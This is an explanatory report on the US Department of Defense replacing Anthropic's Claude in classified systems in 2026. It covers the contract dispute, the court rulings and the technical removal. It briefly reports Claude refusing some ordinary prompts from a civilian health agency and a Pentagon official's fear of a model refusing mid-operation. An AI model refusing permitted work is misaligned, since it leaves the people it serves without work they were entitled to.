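# The Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's Claude in classified work, 2026

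## How Claude entered classified military work and why the Pentagon turned against it

In 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) replaced Anthropic's language model Claude with other companies' models in its classified systems. The two had quarreled over a contract term because Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, would not let the military use Claude for everything the law allows. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (The Star, 2026) reports that a senior defense official told Bloomberg in late May that 25 heavy users of the department's AI tools, in five military commands, were testing possible replacements, including models from OpenAI and Google. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent,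 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying on 10 September that about 90% of those workloads had moved. By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

The move to replace Claude began about three months before the tests became public in May. The break with Anthropic and the six-month deadline for removing Claude both came on 27 February. By the official's account, the tests started three days later, which would be 2 March. On 1 May, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026), the Pentagon reached agreements with seven companies to put their models on classified networks.

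### What the software does and where it runs

A large language model is a program that has learned the patterns of language from an enormous body of text and can answer written requests, called prompts. Given tools such as a search engine or a database, it can also carry out a series of steps without someone directing each one, and is then called an agent. Much of what it does for a military staff is office work. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, found the armed services using such software for jobs from tech support to finding files. The Pentagon also wanted it for intelligence analysis and logistics. An intelligence officer with several hundred reports to read might ask which ones mention a particular port, then ask for a summary of those.

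Some of the work is much closer to combat. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had built Claude into its Maven Smart System, a platform that staffs use on military networks to analyse intelligence, plan operations and work out targets. Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post, reported that Maven drew on a vast amount of classified data during the US campaign in Iran to supply targets and rank them by priority in real time. The Star noted that the extent of Claude's own role in targeting is not public.

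A classified network is a closed government computer network cleared to hold secret or more sensitive information. People working on one can't open a chatbot's website, so someone has to install a copy of the model inside the network. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the process in her 27 August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic gives the model to the department or to a main contractor, and cloud providers and the department test it before anyone may use it in operations. Once it is running, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To get a newer model, the department has to install a complete replacement and test that too.

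The Pentagon grades the sensitivity of data in cloud systems by Impact Level. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is restricted but not secret, and level 6 covers secret information. GenAI.mil, the portal that gives Pentagon staff commercial AI models for everyday work, handles only unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for roughly three million civilian and military employees, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). In early 2026, an officer might therefore have used Gemini for a slide deck on an unclassified network and Claude, through Maven, for intelligence on a classified one.

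### How Claude got in

Claude reached the military through other companies' products. Defense and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024, and by that November Anthropic had partnerships with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, again on partners' platforms. Anthropic built the Claude Gov versions for national security customers, with fewer restrictions than the commercial model. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's work allowed uses such as the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

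The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorized Claude for cloud work at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which do not cover secret data. Claude came to run on classified networks through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir.

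In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Albon reported that the four were to develop "agentic" ways of working for national security missions, though the department did not specify which ones. Anthropic's agreement was for two years.

Although the four suppliers were now equal on paper, only Claude was available on classified systems, as Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported in the weeks before the break. ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok were available on unclassified systems. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that classified work would require a new or modified agreement, so the July award had not cleared the way for OpenAI, at least, to do that work. Anthropic had a head start in classified work, with a partner whose platform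 the military already used for classified operations and a version of its model made for such customers. A senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, and Michael later called the reliance on a single model a mistake.

### What changed

Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026. The Pentagon had also granted the clearance while the two restrictions were in force.

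The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. One of Axios' sources said the clause hardly matters for unclassified work, where people mostly want help with their PowerPoint slides. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued a memorandum that required "any lawful use" language in every contract through which the department buys AI services. The dispute worsened after the military used Claude in the raid on Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. The Pentagon said that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns afterwards, which Anthropic denied.

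On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Judge Lin later counted that against the government. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

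### From 27 February to 6 March 2026

President Trump acted about an hour before the deadline, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, he announced on Truth Social, his social media platform, that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but that agencies "like the Department of War" would get six months to phase it out. He told Anthropic to be helpful during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences".

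A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company. He added that Anthropic would continue to serve the department for up to six months. Anthropic's lawyers soon pointed out in court that the military would keep using, in the middle of operations, a product its secretary had just called a risk to national security.

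A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, which lets the government exclude it. Hegseth announced one in his post before the paperwork existed.

Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude with ChatGPT in classified military environments. The same day, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its government AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), OpenAI later had to amend its agreements, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he should not have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

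Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum on Monday, 2 March. Tests of rival models began the same day, according to the official's later account. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. Michael was still negotiating with Amodei that morning, and sent him a revised draft of the contract with the comment that "we are very close here". On 5 March the department made the designation public, "effective immediately", in a statement that Fortune (2026) quoted.

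As the last step, the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days. Of the two courts that reviewed the affair, Judge Lin's dates the order to 5 March and the appeals court in Washington dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Two courts were involved because the Pentagon had made its two designations under different laws. Judge Lin's court in California reviewed the one made under the narrower law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The other was made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a broader law that is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That statute requires challenges to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington and bars other courts from hearing them, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department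 of War* (2026) explains. A win for Anthropic in California therefore could not lift the second designation.

### Timeline, March to December 2026

The dates for the Washington case follow the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

- 9 March: Anthropic sues in both courts.
- 17 March: Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says it will take more than a month to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
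- Late March: Judge Lin issues a preliminary injunction against the government.
- 8 April: The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considers the case, but agrees to hear it quickly.
- 1 May: The Pentagon signs agreements with seven companies for classified networks.
- 19 May: The D.C. Circuit hears oral argument.
- Late May: Bloomberg reports the tests by 25 users.
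- 27 August: Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims and finds the Section 3252 designation unlawful.
- 3 September: A top Pentagon official reaffirms the blacklist, as reported by Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.
- 10 September: Michael says that the work on Maven moved months ago and that the rest will follow by the end of the month.
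- 25 September: The D.C. Circuit upholds the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one.
- Early October: News comes that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products.
- 13 October: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.
- 20 November: The request is still open, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it.

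## "All lawful uses" and the two restrictions Anthropic kept

An "all lawful uses" clause lets the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use a model for anything the law allows. It replaces the supplier's usage policy, which lists applications that customers normally promise to avoid, and adds no prohibitions of its own. The permitted uses change with the law, expanding when Congress loosens a statute or government lawyers interpret one more permissively, and shrinking when a court rules against them.

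Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), made the clause standard. It gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, or until 8 July, to carry this out. The instruction appears under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", and the same paragraph rules out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. Elsewhere Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behavior follows what people intend. The memorandum does not specify who decides whether a doubtful use is lawful. In practice the Pentagon's lawyers would decide first, and a supplier that had signed the clause could object only by arguing that they had misread the law.

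### From the GenAI.mil talks to the refusal

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic conceded most of what the Pentagon wanted. Judge Lin's account of the talks, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), does not list the restrictions Anthropic gave up. By January the policy for the Pentagon's work allowed even some intelligence collection. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

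*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defines the two restrictions most fully. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence but objected to mass domestic surveillance. He also objected, for the time being, to weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, because he thought current models were too unreliable.

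*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Michael was outraged in early December by Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles flying toward the United States, which Anthropic's models could help to stop. The two sides gave starkly different accounts of the discussion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Michael later said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, very probably the same conversation, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the restrictions. On that basis, his memorandum of 2 March accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

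Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language from that day until 4 March. On 15 January Amodei explained his proposed guardrails in detail and said they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail, not from any wish to second-guess the military. The emails became public in court on 30 June, and The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the guardrails "just not workable" and offering "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected Amodei's distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. In another message he asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Amodei objected to that principle because US law permits domestic surveillance.

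The 24 February meeting was mostly civil. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable". He said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not say Claude was unsafe or insecure. Then he gave the ultimatum, with its two threats of designation and compulsion under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The Pentagon needed neither threat if it only wanted a different supplier, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

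The Next Web reports that Amodei told Michael the Pentagon's last draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". O'Brien (2026) reported that Anthropic objected to the new language but said it was not walking away from the talks. In his public refusal on 26 February, Amodei repeated the offer of a smooth handover and promised to keep Claude available, with the two restrictions, for as long as the department needed it. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon responded by calling him a liar with a God complex.

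### What the law, a contract and a model's training can each prevent

The law binds the government whichever model it uses, and no supplier can waive it. A contract binds only its parties, and if the buyer breaks a term, the seller can sue or end the deal. Developers also train the model itself to decline certain requests, and it then tends to decline them no matter who asks or what the contract permits. An "all lawful uses" clause removes the contractual limits but, on its face, does not change the training, so a model that the Pentagon bought under such a clause could still refuse a lawful request.

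In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix. Models can also fail to refuse. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) reports that the public version of ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded requests about surveillance. This result is a reason not to rely too heavily on training to prevent surveillance.

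Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, software that watches for harmful activity and can intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov has a weaker version of the monitoring software. It cannot block anything, and it records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. Judge Lin found that the usage policy for the Pentagon's work was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. For Claude Gov, this finding contradicts Fortune's February report that Anthropic also enforced the two restrictions through safeguards in its models.

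Before the break, Axios' sources disagreed about how much Anthropic could see of the Pentagon's use of Claude. One doubted that the company could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use. Another said that it did have visibility and was confident that customers followed its policies. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no direct view of what the department did with the model. The company had to rely on the Pentagon to honor the two restrictions. If an intelligence unit had broken the terms on a classified network, Anthropic might have learned of it from a partner or a newspaper, or might never have known.

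### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's case rests on the premise that an elected government decides how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, made the same argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote that those most accountable to the American people should define the terms of war, "not … profit-seeking corporations". Amodei accepted the premise, writing in his refusal that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A week later, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, added that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

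The premise is sound, but it proves less than the Pentagon needed. The government's right to choose its methods and suppliers does not obviously entitle it to one company's product on whatever terms it likes. Thayer himself grants that a company may decline the government's business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

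The Pentagon also maintained that the law sets all the limits it needs. But the law is the safeguard the Pentagon described only if it already forbids what Anthropic feared, and in that case writing the same ban into the contract would have restricted the Pentagon very little further.

What counts as lawful also depends on who interprets the law. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes two programs that government lawyers approved in secret after the attacks of 11 September 2001: StellarWind, the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping program, and the CIA's torture of prisoners. The government considered both lawful while they ran. The public saw the legal memoranda only years later, and independent lawyers then widely rejected them.

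Officials objected on practical grounds, telling Axios that the military could not work with a supplier if it had to argue over individual uses, before or after the fact. This is a real problem, because nobody has fixed the number of people at which surveillance becomes "mass", and Anthropic's lawyers and the department's would have to dispute whether a given counterintelligence database had crossed the line. But the problem comes from loose wording, which the parties could have tightened. Michael evidently thought they nearly had when he wrote on 4 March that they were "very close".

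Michael's greatest worry was that a supplier might interfere during an operation. After the raid that captured Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that Anthropic called the question routine, while the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael said on a podcast that he had wondered what would happen if the software went down during the next such raid, or if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened", and Americans were left at risk. When he raised this with Hegseth, it was a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leadership.

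Judge Lin's findings remove most of the factual basis for that fear. Anthropic could not shut Claude down or alter it once it was running. Nothing in the record showed that the company had sought any part in operations beyond the usage policy, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection to the use in question. A contract clause cannot stop a raid by itself, because someone in the military has to decide to obey it. The refusal that Michael imagined would come from the model's training, which an "all lawful uses" clause does not change. The remedy is to test the model before deployment, as the department and the cloud providers already did.

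A smaller problem remains. When a case arises that nobody foresaw, an officer who takes the contract seriously has to break its terms or call the supplier. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, Anthropic's solution was the phone call, which was a bad solution. An exception for missile defense, agreed in advance, would have served both sides better.

### Anthropic's argument

Amodei argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. When analysis was slow and expensive, lawmakers did not need to forbid what no agency had the staff to do. The obvious reply is that updating the law is Congress's job, and that a company that fills the gap is making public policy without a vote.

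The ACLU and CDT cite a New York Times report that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its models on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That may include information collected under Section 702, which lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The government has nearly 300,000 targets under Section 702 and also collects the messages of many Americans in touch with them. The two groups support Anthropic but say this raises important questions about where the company drew its line.

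The objection is stronger when the government has fewer suppliers to choose from. A company's terms govern its own product, and if several companies offer comparable models, the government can switch to another, so no one company sets national policy. Through 2025, Claude was the only such model on the Pentagon's classified networks, which gave Anthropic's terms more weight than they would otherwise have had.

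Anthropic also argued that the maker of a model knows best how it fails. Amodei told Michael that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not safe for either of the excluded uses. In domestic surveillance, it might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The Pentagon could answer that it tests every model itself and knows its own missions better than Anthropic, which does not know them. One of Axios' sources said that the companies do not fully understand how or why their models will respond in some situations. This weakens Anthropic's claim to special knowledge but also strengthens the case for caution.

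The argument from failure applies much better to autonomous weapons than to surveillance. A more reliable model would be less likely to pick the wrong target, but it would also be more threatening as a tool for compiling accurate files on millions of people. Amodei's main objection to mass surveillance was that it is "incompatible with democratic values", and his knowledge of Claude gives him no more authority on that than any other citizen has.

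His remaining ground was that a seller may set the terms of sale. The history supported Anthropic here, since the restrictions had been in force for two years, the Pentagon had worked under them and praised the product, and the Pentagon then asked for the change. Still, GenAI.mil was a new deployment, and a buyer may ask for new terms for one, though the seller may refuse. Judge Lin wrote that the department was free to choose the supplier it preferred. None of the measures Anthropic challenged before her used the Defense Production Act, so she did not have to decide whether the government could have compelled the company to sell without the restrictions.

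### A hard case: profiles of Americans from purchased data

Mass surveillance means collecting or analyzing information about large numbers of people without a specific reason to suspect each of them. A database of everyone's movements can qualify even if every record in it was for sale, while a wiretap on one suspect does not, however intrusive it is.

Suppose one of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies buys a year of phone location records for an American city, along with web browsing records, though nobody in the city is under suspicion. It uses a model to work out who owns each phone, where they sleep, work and worship, and whom they meet.

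The Pentagon already buys this data routinely. ACLU and CDT cite a January 2021 memorandum in which the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. The agency kept the American records in a separate database that its staff could search with internal approval. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, which lets users draw a shape on a map, see every tracked device inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Another broker, X-Mode, sold data to the military from phone apps that included a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app. Several parts of the Pentagon have also bought "netflow" records, which can reveal the websites a person visits. One buyer was the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which also vetted Anthropic for its clearance.

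No federal statute clearly forbids any of this. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, a court order or a subpoena when the government demands certain data from communications and computing providers, but it does not cover data brokers. The Pentagon holds that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not cover purchases. The Pentagon's 2016 manual lets intelligence staff deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans, which includes anything the public can buy, if they reasonably believe it is necessary for a department function.

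The main legal dispute is over the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect some records that people give to a third party, such as a bank or a phone company. The Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that the government needs a warrant to obtain seven days of a phone's past locations from the phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that does not address purchases of data. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has offered other theories, including that intelligence work is a special case and that the company selling the data can consent to the sale.

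The ACLU and CDT reject this reading. They argue that the Court in *Carpenter* was troubled by how easily the government could reconstruct anyone's past movements from a database that covered everybody, and that a purchased database gives it the same power. That seems the better reading of the Court's reasons, though the agencies are right that the government in *Carpenter* demanded the data rather than buying it. When the two groups filed their brief in March 2026, the Supreme Court had agreed to hear *United States v. Chatrie*, another case in which they had raised these questions.

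Purchased location records often come without names, but a federal appeals court observed in 2021 that a few points of someone's location history are almost always enough to identify the person. Claude or a similar model can match the records to names and combine them with browsing records and social media posts. The ACLU and CDT estimate that work that would have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months now takes moments. They say neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has addressed this ability to turn scattered records into a file on each person. Amodei gave the same example in his refusal, saying that individually harmless records become "a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

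The two contract terms treat the steps differently.

| What the agency does | US law as of March 2026 | "All lawful uses" | Anthropic's restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the records | No statute clearly forbids it; the Fourth Amendment is in dispute | Irrelevant, since no model is involved | Irrelevant, for the same reason |
| Has the model trace the phone of one suspected foreign spy | The agencies see no need for a warrant if they bought the data | Permits it | Permits it, as counterintelligence |
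| Has the model search worldwide data for foreigners, with many Americans' records mixed in | The agencies may regard the American records as unintentional | Permits it | Unclear |
| Has the model identify and profile everyone in an American city | No statute clearly forbids it; the Supreme Court has not ruled on it | Permits it, unless government lawyers judge it unlawful | Forbids it |

Data that mixed Americans with foreigners would have caused the most trouble. An agency that buys a worldwide dataset can say it wants information about foreigners and that the Americans in it are there by accident, even though it knew beforehand that they would be. The ACLU and CDT argue that agencies have stretched such words before. A law once let the government demand business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations, and the NSA used it for nearly a decade to collect records of almost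 every phone call in the United States, on the theory that a few might prove useful later. "Mass surveillance of Americans" would be just as easy to stretch, and Anthropic could not have watched how the Pentagon applied the phrase.

The people in the database could not easily take over enforcement either. They would have to show a court that the agency had probably watched them, which is very hard when the program is secret, and the government could then ask the judge to dismiss the case to protect state secrets. A written ban would at least have given the Pentagon's own lawyers a plain reason to say no. But it would have covered only Claude, and the agency would have kept the records and could have given them to another company's model.

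## Removing Claude from classified systems

On 6 March 2026 Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks. CBS News reported in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* that her memo reached senior leaders on 9 March. Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that Davies wanted officials to begin with the systems behind critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense.

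The order also covered contractors. The Pentagon's contracting officers had 30 days to notify them. Each company then had to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work and certify by the end of the 180 days that it had done so.

### A deadline that moved

The 180 days from 6 March end on 2 September. Hegseth's post of 27 February had allowed Anthropic's services to continue for at most six months, until 27 August. Neither deadline was kept. The end-of-August target in later reports probably comes from Hegseth's post.

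On 26 March Judge Lin issued her preliminary injunction, which barred the Pentagon from enforcing the Section 3252 designation or giving any instruction to carry it out. She delayed the injunction by seven days, so it took effect on 2 April, the same day Davies issued a new removal memo. The new memo is almost identical to the earlier one, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), except that it no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". It also restarted the 180-day period, moving the deadline to 29 September.

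| Instruction | Time allowed | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to its contractors, 9 July | A fixed date | 1 September |

The memo's wording changed because of the injunction. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the Pentagon from removing Claude because of the designation, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and allowed it to move to other providers by any lawful means. A memo that repeats the old order without the reason barely complies, though the injunction did allow a customer to change suppliers simply because it wanted to.

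In its April report to the court, the government said the department would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers", according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). In the same report, the government said it had withdrawn its earlier guidance, restored access to Anthropic's products and told contractors to reinstate them, according to the legal news site Mondaq (2026). A company that worked for both the Pentagon and a civilian agency could therefore have had one instruction to reinstate Claude and another to remove it by the end of September. In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin held that the department had acted unlawfully in ordering the removal because of the designation, but she again left it free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

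Much of the 180 days was spent passing the order down. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May, 49 days into the period. The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors on 9 July. It gave them until 1 August to find and report every use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove those products, reserving the last four weeks for paperwork and contract changes. Some contractors had heard earlier, but a company that first learned of the deadline from this notice had 54 days to complete the removal.

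An exemption could keep Claude in use for longer. Only Davies could grant one, "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for work that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. The unit requesting the exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

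The terms of the exemption conflicted with the order in which systems were to be cleared of Claude. Missile defense was near the top of the list, but it was also the kind of work that might qualify for an exemption. In March, any commander using a language model on a classified network could also argue that no alternative existed, because Claude was the only one there.

### Finding where Claude was in use

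A unit has to know where it uses Claude before it can replace it. This is fairly manageable on a classified network, because administrators can check which programs send requests to the installed copy.

Claude is harder to remove from contractors' own systems, because software companies build on one another's products. For example, a firm that makes aircraft parts might buy a document search tool from a small supplier that passes difficult questions to Claude through a commercial cloud service. The firm's employees would see a search box and might not know that Anthropic is involved. Breaking Defense noted that even taking the inventory and filing an accurate report could be complicated, and contractors had to do both themselves, through an online form. Turner told Alper that a contractor might also struggle to show that its software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

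Several people told Reuters, in a story that the radio station WDEZ carried on 19 March, that Pentagon staff had widely used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Programs written with Claude Code can keep running after the tool is removed, and they send no requests to Claude that an administrator could trace. But nobody can then use Claude Code to maintain them.

### Getting a new model approved

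Replacing one model with another can be quick. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir told Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. A program that uses a language model sends it text and receives text in return. If the new model accepts requests in a similar form, an engineer may need to do little more than change where the program sends them.

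Before that, the new model has to pass security reviews. According to Judge Lin, before the Pentagon approved each new version of Claude, the department and the cloud providers tested the model's security, then gave it prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its responses with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. A model from a company that had never worked on a classified network would presumably need at least as much testing.

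One contractor told Reuters that recertifying the systems that ran on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, put the time at 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

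By Saunders's estimate, a replacement that began in March 2026 would have ended between March and September 2027. The Pentagon's accounts put the end six to twelve months earlier. Part of the gap may be that Saunders was describing a whole new system, while Palantir was changing one component of Maven, which already had its approvals. Senior officials also wanted the replacement done, and most Pentagon software projects can't rely on that kind of support.

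### Rebuilding Maven's prompts and workflows

Maven had already lost one supplier over the ethics of military AI. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, with Google as an early partner. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In 2026 Palantir had to replace Claude in Maven.

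Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that the system used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code. One of them said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software (The Star, *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other national security agencies were potentially worth more than $1 billion, which gave it a strong incentive to make these changes quickly.

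A workflow is a series of automated tasks that depend on one another. Suppose a workflow reads each new intelligence report, uses a model to extract the time and place of every vehicle sighting, and sends the results to a map. The prompt specifies how to write coordinates and what to do if a report names only a village. In that case, Claude might leave the coordinates blank, while another model with the same prompt might fill in the center of the village. The map would then show a precise sighting that nobody had reported, and no error message would warn the analyst.

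To catch this, developers have to run old reports with known answers through the new model, compare the results, rewrite the prompt and try again. They have to do it for every workflow. One run of each may not be enough either. A contractor complained to Reuters that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query, and a tester can discover that only by asking more than once. (The department was comparing several possible replacements at the time.)

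The amount of work involved in removing Claude depends on how the military used it. Users can put the same questions to a new chatbot right away, but an agent that someone has adjusted over several months to search particular databases has to be rebuilt. In March, Kahn described Claude as more like a chatbot than an agent. He said it sat "on top" of existing software, appeared only in certain places and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. But Pentagon developers complained to Reuters that they would lose agents they had created to sift through vast amounts of data. Kahn and the developers may have been describing different networks, or Kahn may have meant agents that take action in the world.

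### Retraining the people who used it

After some months with Claude, an analyst knows which prompts work badly and which answers need a second look. Most of that knowledge does not carry over to a new model. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to hand too much over to a machine), expected a "slightly heightened risk" of it early in the change. People would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. According to Scientific American, power users, who relied on Claude most heavily, had the most to lose because they had built the most elaborate workflows.

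Some staff resisted. One contractor told Reuters that the department's career IT staff hated the order because it came just when they had persuaded operators to trust AI. A Pentagon technologist said some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. An official said people were complying, since "no one wants to end their career over this", but that some had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

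Others were waiting for the dispute to end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting on a settlement within the six months. Contractors had to decide whether to move straight to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Waiting was reasonable in March, since the two sides had still been negotiating on the 4th and Judge Lin blocked the designation three weeks later. But if no settlement came, a unit that had waited would have less time to test the new model, and testing was the part of the job that needed the most time.

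Reuters's sources were mostly anonymous, and those who disliked the order had more reason to talk to a reporter. Their complaints are better evidence that the change was unpopular than that Claude's rivals could not do the work. One senior official acknowledged the developers' frustration over Claude Code but thought they should not have relied on a single tool.

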